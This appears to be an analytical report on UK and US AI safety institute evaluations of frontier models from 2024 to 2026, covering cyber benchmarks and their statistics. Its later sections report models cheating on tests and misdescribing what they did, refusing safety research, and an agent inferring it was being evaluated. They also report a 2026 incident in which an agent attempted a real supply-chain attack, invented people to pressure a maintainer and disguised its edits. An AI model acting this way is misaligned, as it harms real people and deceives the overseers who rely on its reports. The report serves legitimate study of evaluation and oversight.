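UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person from getting harmful answers. The evidence is strong because both institutes found large effects. They also noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other public models. The tests covered only the model's own refusals, not other measures a developer can use, such as monitoring accounts for misuse.

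### What the comparisons establish

The upgraded Claude was probably somewhat better than the June version at several technical tasks. It led on most of UK AISI's measures and most of the MLAgentBench tasks. Together these results are stronger evidence than any single gap, but they are less independent than they look because UK AISI counted many of the same cyber tasks under several skills.

A small gain over public models is useful for a release decision, but it does not show how dangerous any of those models were. Measuring the danger would have required uplift studies, which the exercise did not include. The institutes also did not test skills such as persuading people to reveal passwords, and very few tasks were hard enough to challenge a professional attacker. They declined to say whether the model was safe to release.

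Comparing each model with its predecessors can also miss a steady rise in capability, because each release may look like a small step. According to notes on the cyber chapter (*Section 3*) of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model had a single-attempt success rate of 100% on 35 of the Cybench challenges. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.5% on the full set of 40.

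## The joint test of OpenAI's o1, December 2024

US AISI and UK AISI published their second joint report on 18 December 2024, a month after the first. It covers o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and released on 5 December. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentions the tests but not the results, so people could use the model for nearly two weeks before they could read the findings.

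According to US AISI and UK AISI's public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 performed largely on par with the reference models, except on a group of security challenges involving cryptography.

| Test | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, ten attempts (US AISI) | 45% | 35% (upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview) |
| Cyber tasks, non-expert level (UK AISI) | 79% | 90% (upgraded Claude) |
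| Cyber tasks, apprentice level (UK AISI) | 36% or 46% | 46% (upgraded Claude) |
| MLAgentBench (US AISI) | 48% | 49% (upgraded Claude and o1-preview) |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 50% | 67% (upgraded Claude) |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 57% | 58% (o1-preview) |

### What changed since November

The December test covered three of the four domains in the November test: cyber, biology, and software and AI development. The institutes dropped the safeguard tests, which had produced the largest effects in the November report, so the December report contains no evidence about how well o1's safeguards work. They did not explain the omission, but the version of o1 they received lacked some of the protective measures that OpenAI planned for the public model, so jailbreak results would have been a poor guide to the product.

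The institutes adapted their agents to the tool-calling and formatting faults of the early version of o1 they tested, but warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher on many tests. They made no claims about other versions of o1, including the one OpenAI released.

Experts from other US agencies took part this time. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the models' attempts at the American cyber challenges. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the challenges were, and on what the models might do in real operations. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. US AISI published none of the experts' opinions, so readers cannot tell whether the cyber specialists thought the challenges resembled real attacks.

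UK AISI did not repeat the November exercise in which its specialists gave a model hints on cyber tasks it had failed. It wrote that time constraints prevented it from assessing the ceiling of o1's capabilities.

### Eighteen Cybench challenges against fourteen

o1 solved 18 of the 40 Cybench challenges in at least one of ten attempts. The upgraded Claude and o1-preview each solved 14. US AISI's standard errors are about 8 points for each score, which anyone can check from the number of successes:

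√(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.080

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 39) ≈ 0.076

If o1 and Claude had attempted two unrelated sets of challenges, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(0.080² + 0.076²), or about 11 points, which is larger than the 10-point gap itself.

But the models attempted the same challenges, so it is better to compare them one challenge at a time. o1 solved everything that Claude solved, plus four more. The other 36 challenges do not help to separate the two models, because both solved them or both failed. If the models were equally good, each of the four differing challenges would be like a coin toss, and the chance that all four would favour the same model is:

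2 × (1/2)^4 = 0.125

This is an exact two-sided sign test. With only four differing challenges, it cannot produce a probability below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The smallest number that could is six, all in the same direction.

The repeated attempts provide more information than this test uses. Three of o1's extra successes were cryptography challenges that none of the four other models solved in ten attempts each. o1 solved one of them in all ten attempts, another in three, and the last in only one. The single success could easily disappear if US AISI ran the test again, but the ten successes were not luck, since the other models failed all 40 of their attempts at that challenge.

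US AISI had also tested the four reference models on Cybench in November, and no model's total changed by more than one challenge between the two reports. The tested version of o1 led by four, well beyond that variation, so it is reasonable to conclude that it was better than the other models at these 40 challenges, mostly because of cryptography. It is much less certain that it would also lead on 40 new challenges.

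o1 went on solving challenges late in its budget of 100 messages, when the other models had mostly levelled off. A higher limit might therefore have helped o1 more than the others. Even so, the hardest challenge it solved was one that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already solved in November, which had taken the first human team 75 minutes. Every model failed all 16 challenges that had taken human teams longer.

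### A conflict over the apprentice tasks

On UK AISI's own cyber tasks, o1 had no lead. It solved 79% of the non-expert tasks, while the upgraded Claude solved 90%. On non-expert network operations tasks, it was slightly behind both Claude versions, though within the margin of error. It solved no vulnerability task that every other model had failed, while Claude solved a practitioner-level one that o1 did not. The two institutes' results are compatible because o1's advantage on Cybench came from cryptography, which UK AISI does not rate as a separate skill.

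The apprentice-level result for o1 is unclear because the institutes published two different figures. They reported 46% for both o1 and the upgraded Claude in the summary that opens the technical report's cyber part, but 36% for o1 and 46% for Claude in the results section and the public summary.

The results section lists 13 apprentice tasks. Solving six of them gives 46%, but no number of successes gives 36%, since four would be 31% and five would be 38%. The 36% could come from solving five of 14 tasks, and UK AISI did have 14 apprentice tasks in November. It could also be a copying mistake, since o1's score for finding vulnerabilities at apprentice level, which appears a few lines later, is also 36%. The same section reports a score of 60% on three operating-system tasks, which is also impossible, so the task counts may be wrong too.

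With so few tasks, each one is worth 7 or 8 points and the standard error is about 14. A score of 36% would put o1 one or two tasks behind Claude, and 46% would make them equal. Neither would show a real difference between the models. Still, readers of only the public summary would think o1 was clearly weaker, while readers of only the technical report's opening would think the models had tied. The figure also matters because UK AISI later used success on apprentice-level tasks to track progress across models.

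In separate testing, UK AISI saw o1-preview warn users when a technique it recommended might set off security alerts, and advise them on how to avoid the alerts. UK AISI thought o1 could probably do the same, because o1 had done better on the automated network tasks. This is plausible, but UK AISI did not report testing o1 for it.

### Biology with tools and without answer choices

US AISI used the same five LAB-Bench question sets as in November, and UK AISI again withheld its biology findings. With tools, o1 appeared weaker than the human experts on four of the sets and about equal on questions about tables. The software packages for handling DNA greatly improved o1's answers to sequence questions, bringing it close to the experts, but helped only marginally with cloning.

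US AISI then had the model answer each cloning question 20 times and counted only the most frequent answer. If a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time, a single answer will usually be wrong, but the most frequent of 20 answers will usually be right. Scored this way, o1 matched the experts. The method is realistic because a person with no idea of the right answer could use it, whereas pass@10 requires a way to recognise success. However, the set has only 33 questions, and US AISI did not try the method on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

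The other new test measured how much the models gain from having answer choices to eliminate. US AISI took five types of sequence question, 40 of each, and removed the answer choices. It chose types with a single correct answer, such as the length of a copied stretch of DNA, so that a program could grade them. o1 and most of the reference models did worse without the choices, except when counting the fragments left after an enzyme cuts a DNA sequence, where the choices seem to give little help.

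Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one. For example, US AISI marked a length of 380 as wrong because the correct answer was 379. That error would probably not matter to a biologist who wanted a rough idea of a fragment's length. So the scores on questions without answer choices probably understate o1's practical usefulness somewhat, while the multiple-choice scores overstate its understanding.

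US AISI wrote that it was uncertain how these abilities would translate into real-world risk because it had no data from studies of people doing laboratory work with the model's help.

### Software and AI development

On MLAgentBench, o1 averaged 48%, and the upgraded Claude and o1-preview both averaged 49%. When US AISI counted each model's best result from ten attempts, o1 scored 81%, o1-preview 78% and Claude 73%, but the differences were within the margins of error. On the task of making a language model run faster, o1 scored 41% and the next best model 14%. The institutes described the test as having nine tasks, but their detailed results list only eight, and the published averages match those eight.

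o1's worst result came on UK AISI's software tests, where it scored 50% against 67% for the upgraded Claude. Part of this gap comes from a family of tasks called Bugged Tools, in which a model must use tools that may be faulty and notice when they are. o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for o1-preview and 72% for Claude. The early version of o1 tested had known tool-calling problems, so the low score may reflect those problems more than o1's programming skill.

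UK AISI also classified the Bugged Tools family inconsistently. Its task list puts the family under general reasoning, but its averages can be reproduced only if the family counts as software engineering. Without Bugged Tools, o1 scores about 54% on software engineering and Claude about 66%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 12. If UK AISI had counted the family as general reasoning, o1's score in that category would have fallen from 57% to about 54%, while o1-preview's would have risen slightly to 59%.

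UK AISI checked its software agent for serious faults by running practice tasks with Claude and GPT-4o. Apart from fixing those faults, it did not tune the agent to improve scores. This probably put o1 at a disadvantage, since o1 had different problems from Claude and GPT-4o.

o1 did have strengths in these tests. It scored highest on all three difficulty levels of GAIA, the public benchmark of questions for AI assistants, with 44% on the middle level compared with 33% for o1-preview and 29% for Claude. On tasks that take an expert less than an hour, o1 succeeded in 55% of single attempts, slightly less often than o1-preview (60%) and Claude (58%). With repeated attempts, it solved 84%, slightly more than either. It could do about as many of these tasks as the other models, but less reliably. No model did well on the machine-learning tasks, where o1 and Claude both succeeded about 2% of the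 time.

### The same Claude in two reports

The same model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appears in both joint reports, so any change in its scores must come from chance or from changes in the tests.

| Test of the upgraded Claude | November | December | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, ten attempts | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 35% (14 of 40) | None in the main settings |
| UK cyber tasks, apprentice level | 36% | 46% | 14 tasks, then 13 |
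| MLAgentBench | 57% | 49% | Fewer tasks, more attempts, different limits |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 67% | One task family added |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | About 50% | Two task families added |

Cybench is the closest match. Both times, US AISI gave each model ten attempts at 40 challenges with a limit of 100 messages. Claude's total rose by one challenge, which could easily be chance. But something else seems to have changed, because all four models did better on one web-security challenge in December than in November, and it is unlikely that they all got lucky. Out of ten attempts, Claude went from seven successes to ten, the June version of Claude from four to ten, o1-preview from six to ten, and GPT-4o from two to four. Perhaps the changes US AISI made to its agent to help o1 also helped the other models, or perhaps it repaired the challenge.

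UK AISI does not say which apprentice-level task it removed after November or whether it changed any difficulty ratings.

The MLAgentBench scores are the hardest to compare. In November, US AISI gave each model five attempts at nine tasks, with up to 60 messages per attempt. In December, it gave ten attempts with up to 100 messages, and the published results omit the house-price prediction task. The missing task does not explain Claude's lower score, which is about 9 points below its November average of 58% on the eight tasks in both reports. The other two models tested both times also did worse on those eight tasks, with the June Claude falling from 44% to 30% and GPT-4o from 31% to 24%.

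The models may have done worse, despite being allowed more messages, because of a new time limit. In November, each command could run for ten minutes, so a single attempt could in principle last ten hours, though most finished within four. In December, US AISI ended an attempt once the model's commands had run for two hours in total. Training a machine-learning model takes time, and a tested model that ran out of time before submitting anything probably scored zero. This explanation is a guess, but the drop across all three models shows that the test had become harder.

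Claude's average score on the software tasks held steady between the November and December reports because UK AISI added a family of tasks that pulled it down. In these tasks, the model has to keep a program working after the model itself has been shut down, while an adversary tries to stop the program. Claude succeeded 21% of the time. On the six families in both reports, its average rose from 66% to 75%. Most of that rise came from the task of building a fake copy of Anthropic's programming service, where Claude's success rate went from 20% to 60%, though the published results list only 20 attempts at the task in November and ten in December.

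Because of these shifts, scores from different reports should not be compared. On MLAgentBench, which tests how well a model can improve machine-learning models, Claude's 57% from November is 9 points above o1's 48%, but the gap was 1 point when US AISI tested both under the same conditions in December. Comparisons within a single report are safer, though they still depend on how well each model suits the agent.

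### Three institutes, one model, different scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how easily small choices produced such shifts in the joint pilot on Llama 3.1 405B by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The network is a group of government institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

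One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and US AISI and the Singaporean institute used the same examples. But Singapore's first result was 89.9%, while US AISI got 96.4% and UK AISI 94.8%. The institutes then exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long they allowed its reasoning to be. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

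On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (how much of what the model answers is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

US AISI spent extra time on detailed instructions, had the model reason before answering, and recorded a score of 82.7. UK AISI used basic instructions and recorded 73.3. Singapore also used basic instructions but added four worked examples, and recorded 77.5. The American and British standard errors were 0.3 and 0.4, much smaller than the 9.4-point gap between their scores.

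US AISI also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may account for part of the difference.

The institutes in the pilot shared everything, so they could trace their disagreement over GSM8K to specific lines of code. Outside readers of the two joint reports cannot do this for Claude's changing scores, because the institutes did not publish the complete code and transcripts. The network discussed remedies such as registering the test design in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. It also found it useful to report a range of scores across prompting strategies. UK AISI used only one type of agent in its December cyber tests, so readers have a single score for each model and cannot tell how much another agent design would have changed it.

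## UK tests of named models on simulated cyber-attacks, 2026

By early 2026, the best AI models could often solve the apprentice-level security challenges that earlier models had mostly failed in the 2024 joint tests, and they occasionally solved expert-level ones. Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether models can do this, UK AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack.

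In March 2026, UK AISI published *How do frontier AI agents perform in multi-step cyber-attack scenarios?* The study tested seven language models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. UK AISI reported the first completion of The Last Ones in April and of Cooling Tower in May, so none of the seven models can have completed either one.

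### How UK AISI scores an attempt

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking control of all of it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. This estimate is a weaker baseline than the timed human results that UK AISI has for some of its single challenges.

Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. UK AISI counts the steps the model completes in each attempt and averages the count over all attempts. An attempt counts as a completion only if the model finishes all 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns whether it has finished the task but gets no feedback on partial progress.

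The number of completed attacks and the average number of steps can rank models differently. A model that completes two of ten attempts and no steps in the other eight averages 6.4 steps, while a model that always stops after step 16 averages 16 but never completes the attack. The completion count better shows whether a model can carry out a whole attack alone, and the average better shows how much of the work it could do for a human attacker.

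### Mythos Preview in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave only about 40 organisations access. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed The Last Ones, a simulated cyber-attack, in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

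Most of that six-step lead came from the three completed attempts, which account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps. The other seven attempts averaged about 18:

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 17.7

Without its three best attempts, Mythos Preview did only slightly better than Opus 4.6's average. Leaving those attempts out understates its performance, but shows that it too usually stalled partway.

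Ten attempts are too few to fix the success rate. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. It is much clearer that Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors. UK AISI had given six earlier models a total of 40 attempts with the full budget of 100 million tokens, and none had finished. If all 50 attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the chance that all three successes would fall among Mythos Preview's ten is:

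(10 × 9 × 8) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.006

Mythos Preview did not complete the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the parts with ordinary office technology, so UK AISI could not tell from this failure how well the model would attack industrial equipment.

### The newer Mythos checkpoint and GPT-5.5

UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version from later in the model's development. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives results for this checkpoint and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

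| Model | The Last Ones, completed attempts | The Last Ones, average steps | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint (April) | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | 6 of 10 | Shown only in a chart | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1, 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the account | Shown only in a chart | Not completed |

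The rise from three completions to six could be chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good, nine successes in their 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that it was stronger, because no model had finished Cooling Tower before. UK AISI concluded that a model can become notably more capable without a new release. A published score for "Mythos Preview" therefore needs a date or checkpoint.

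GPT-5.5 has three different scores on The Last Ones. OpenAI reported one completion in ten attempts in its system card, which covers UK AISI's tests before release. UK AISI reported two on 30 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May it reported three. UK AISI did not explain in its May post why the score had changed, but it may have tested different versions of the model. OpenAI had supplied one version close to the one it planned to launch and another that refused fewer cyber requests, and The Decoder labelled the OpenAI model in the May chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber".

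The test established that a second developer's model could finish the range within weeks of the first. The disagreement hardly affects this finding, because with ten attempts each, one, two and three completions are statistically indistinguishable. Axios noted that Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities.

Kimi K3 was the next named model to get its own cyber report. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly found that it trailed the leading closed American models. UK AISI's September post on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, was about unsanctioned actions the model took in simulations rather than how much of a cyber range it could complete.

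### Results on single challenges

UK AISI also kept testing models on single challenges. At practitioner and expert level, each model made five attempts per challenge, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert challenges. No model had completed any of these before April 2025.

The system card for GPT-5.5 has more detailed scores, each with a margin of error:

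| Expert-level challenges | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on a single attempt | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 52.4% ± 19.2 |
| Solved at least once in five attempts | 90.5% ± 12.9 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |

The number of expert challenges can be worked out from these figures. Solving 19 of 21 gives 90.5%, and solving 15 of 21 gives 71.4%. The margins also match a 95% confidence interval for 21 challenges:

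1.96 × √(0.905 × 0.095 / 20) ≈ 0.129

With five attempts, GPT-5.5 solved four more challenges than GPT-5.4. The success rates of Mythos Preview (73%) and GPT-5.5 (66.7%) differ by about seven successes in 105 attempts.

UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on single challenges, but its lead was within the margin of error, and it had the second-highest score for single attempts at expert level. Axios overstated this result when it reported that GPT-5.5 had outperformed Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

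GPT-5.5 solved all the challenges below expert level, so these no longer distinguish the best models. UK AISI estimates that its six longest challenges would each take an expert eight hours or more. In the May tests, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under that limit and the sixth every time without it. If UK AISI tested the same version of GPT-5.5 throughout, the expert challenges the model failed were shorter than these, so the time a person needs is an imperfect guide to how hard a challenge is for a model.

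### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are small networks that lack active defenders and the defensive software that real companies often use. A model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It starts with access to the network, so the ranges do not test whether it could break in from outside.

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, if somebody directed it to and it already had network access. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. It reached a similar judgement about GPT-5.5, describing the networks at risk as having no active defences, little monitoring and a slow response to incidents.

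This is a reasonable reading, and networks of that kind are common enough for the result to matter. UK AISI built the ranges around weaknesses that often occur in real systems, such as outdated software. It accordingly advised organisations to take basic precautions: install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep good logs.

Tests outside UK AISI give a little evidence of how models cope with defences. One of the 15 ranges in OpenAI's tests temporarily locks out a model that trips too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 completed it at least once in 16 attempts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex failed. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, found that it succeeded 98% of the time in simulated network attacks but only 54% of the time in challenges about evading detection. Irregular also thought that weak operational security (broadly, an attacker's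 ability to avoid exposure) still limited what the model could do in practice. Defences would therefore probably lower the scores on UK AISI's ranges, but nobody has published a figure for how much.

UK AISI said it was building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test on a real system, in which UK AISI asked models to search its own cloud platform for configuration mistakes. The models acted as defenders, so the test does not measure how well they attack actively defended systems.

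The test conditions also differ from those available to the public. UK AISI normally runs its cyber tests with developers' cyber classifiers switched off, which removes the filters that block dangerous requests, and it lets models use the internet. These conditions suit a test of maximum capability, but an ordinary customer could not expect a "three of ten" success rate from the same model.

### Larger budgets raise the scores

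In the 2024 joint tests, halving the number of messages Claude could send made almost no difference to its cyber score. UK AISI found that such limits mattered more by late 2025. For a study published in March 2026, it and Irregular each gave models much larger budgets than cyber tests normally allow. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's challenges only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

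Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. UK AISI gave the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Gaining another 5.4 points would take 50 million more tokens, as many as the model had already used.

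An attacker could afford these budgets. At the 50-million-token limit, attempts cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A low score on a test with a tight token limit is therefore weak evidence of what someone could achieve by spending a few dollars more.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a later study that measured the effect on time horizons. A time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%.

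| Test | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the best models, single challenges | About 2 hours (2.5M tokens) | About 14 hours (50M tokens) |
| Time horizon of one recent model, single challenges | About 40 minutes (2.5M tokens) | About 4 hours (50M tokens) |
| The Last Ones | No completions (under 30M tokens) | Up to 6 of 10 completed (100M tokens) |

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. UK AISI's longest single challenge in May was 12 hours, so 14 hours is beyond the range it tested. UK AISI had also written that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were so high that time horizons became impossible to calculate. It obtained the 14-hour figure by fitting a curve to the results, and another curve might give a noticeably different answer, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

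UK AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed token budget limits agents most on long tasks. In the April results for The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had budgets of only 10 million tokens, and no model has completed the range with less than 30 million. GPT-4o would be expected to fail with a larger budget too, but this result does not show that.

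For the same reason, a small token cap makes new models look closer to old ones than they are. This affects UK AISI's estimates of how fast capabilities double, which use the 2.5 million token cap to keep results comparable over time. Even the range results probably understate the models' abilities, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were still improving at 100 million tokens.

A larger token budget does not raise scores on every test. McFadyen and colleagues, who are mostly UK AISI staff, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Scores on security, mathematics and command-line tasks kept rising with the budget, but scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, levelled off within the usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a curve of scores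 at each budget instead of a single score. Until they do, comparing two results requires checking the token limit for each, even when both come from the same post. UK AISI's April chart for non-expert and apprentice challenges used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, while its chart for practitioner and expert challenges used 50 million.

### Cheating in the tests

Cheating can make a model look stronger than it is, unlike a cap on tokens, which makes it look weaker. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covered models' attempts to get a result through a shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that was not the target, and probing the test software in case it leaked the answer. No one had prompted the models to cheat.

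UK AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and every model it checked tried to cheat. CyberScoop lists the five models as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. UK AISI published each model's rate only in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate from that chart as 14.1%. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 test runs per model, so GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in about 67 of them. More capable models did not cheat more often, and UK AISI concluded that how developers train a model matters as well as its raw ability.

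A language model served as a monitor and searched the records of the runs. UK AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms, and used examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. The published rates are lower bounds because the monitor probably still missed some cases.

UK AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. They did not reliably admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. CyberScoop wrote that the models would "deceive" their own users, but UK AISI used "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive. The reasoning the models wrote as they worked was not a dependable guide either, because many cheating actions came with no reasoning about cheating.

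These rates count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed, so they should not be subtracted from published scores. UK AISI says that its staff read the transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in any of them. If all 67 of GPT-5.4's detected attempts had succeeded and escaped review, they would have raised its score by about 14 percentage points, which makes the review important.

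UK AISI acknowledges that its assurance covers only cheating its staff could recognise. The published rates come from single challenges, not the ranges, so they do not measure how often models tried to cheat on The Last Ones. An attempt at a range can run to tens of millions of tokens, which probably makes it harder to check by hand than a single challenge. UK AISI warned that its methods may become less effective as models improve, and that pressure to publish quickly could leave too little time for checking.

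CAISI also found that agents can use their tools to cheat, and built software to search its past transcripts for cheating. According to UK AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one UK AISI test, a configuration mistake made the task impossible to solve. The model tried to reach UK AISI's test infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but UK AISI wrote that it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

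## Tests of how models behave, and the institute's own incident

UK AISI found cheating while it was measuring something else. It also runs tests designed to find misconduct, which researchers call alignment or propensity tests. The institute gives a model an ordinary task that includes an opportunity to do harm, and records what the model does when nobody has asked for harm.

Capability evaluations push a model to its limit, but doing so would spoil a test of behaviour, because a model that causes harm on request has only followed instructions. Solving a security challenge once proves that a model can do it, but a model that behaves well in a hundred scenarios may still misbehave in the next one, or may have behaved well because it recognised the test. UK AISI has called testing behaviour a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring capability.

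### Would models sabotage safety research?

In November 2025, UK AISI published alignment tests of three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. Major labs already use AI systems for research, and a model used this way could undermine later systems, for instance by weakening their guardrails or adding subtle bugs to the software that oversees them.

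*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gave the full account in April and added OpenAI's GPT-5 to the models tested. The researchers found no confirmed case of sabotage by any of the four models, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in safety research. A refusal is less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher can see it, but a company relying on these models for safety work would still get less of it done.

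Finding no cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a model sabotaged 3% of its runs at random, 100 runs would still turn up nothing about one time in 20:

0.97^100 ≈ 0.048

The result also holds only for the kinds of scenario tested, and only if the models did not recognize them as tests. Souly and colleagues therefore also studied how well models could tell a test from real use, and how inclined they were to do so. In a separate exercise that April, UK AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

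### The incident of July 2026

Three months later, UK AISI came across serious misconduct that it was not testing for. To compare a new cyber range with an established one, it carried out 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as usual, and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour, and the institute disclosed the episode in August.

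According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected security partners. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. It tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When another user challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But UK AISI wrote that harm was only narrowly avoided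 in several cases, through human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If both models had been equally prone to it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The test assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's single run with unsanctioned action also reused access credentials that another lab's agent had left in public. Mythos 5 probably behaved worse, but 43 runs that influenced one another are a poor basis for estimating a rate.

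Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected the incident was a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That is hard to reconcile with the disclosure, because the institute made it, not a developer, and blamed its own choices for part of what happened. GitHub, which hosts the project, also confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated version

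UK AISI then built a simulation to see whether other models would do the same. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios written by a language model. In most of them, the model under test takes over a difficult security challenge after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. The instructions say which systems are in scope, and nobody suggests attacking anything else. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, generates the response to every command, so the model under test cannot reach a real system. UK AISI ran each scenario five times, with the developers' cyber classifiers off.

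It tested Astra before the public release and published the results on 28 September. Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The GPT-5.5 result comes from a smaller set of scenarios. All three rates are lower bounds for these scenarios, because some runs used up their budget partway through an attack.

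UK AISI looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had most often drawn Astra out of scope in early tests. There, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. These ten do not explain the overall rate. If the 29.2% covers all 500 runs, Astra attacked in about 146 of them, and the other 90 scenarios still average about 27%:

(146 − 26) / 450 ≈ 0.27

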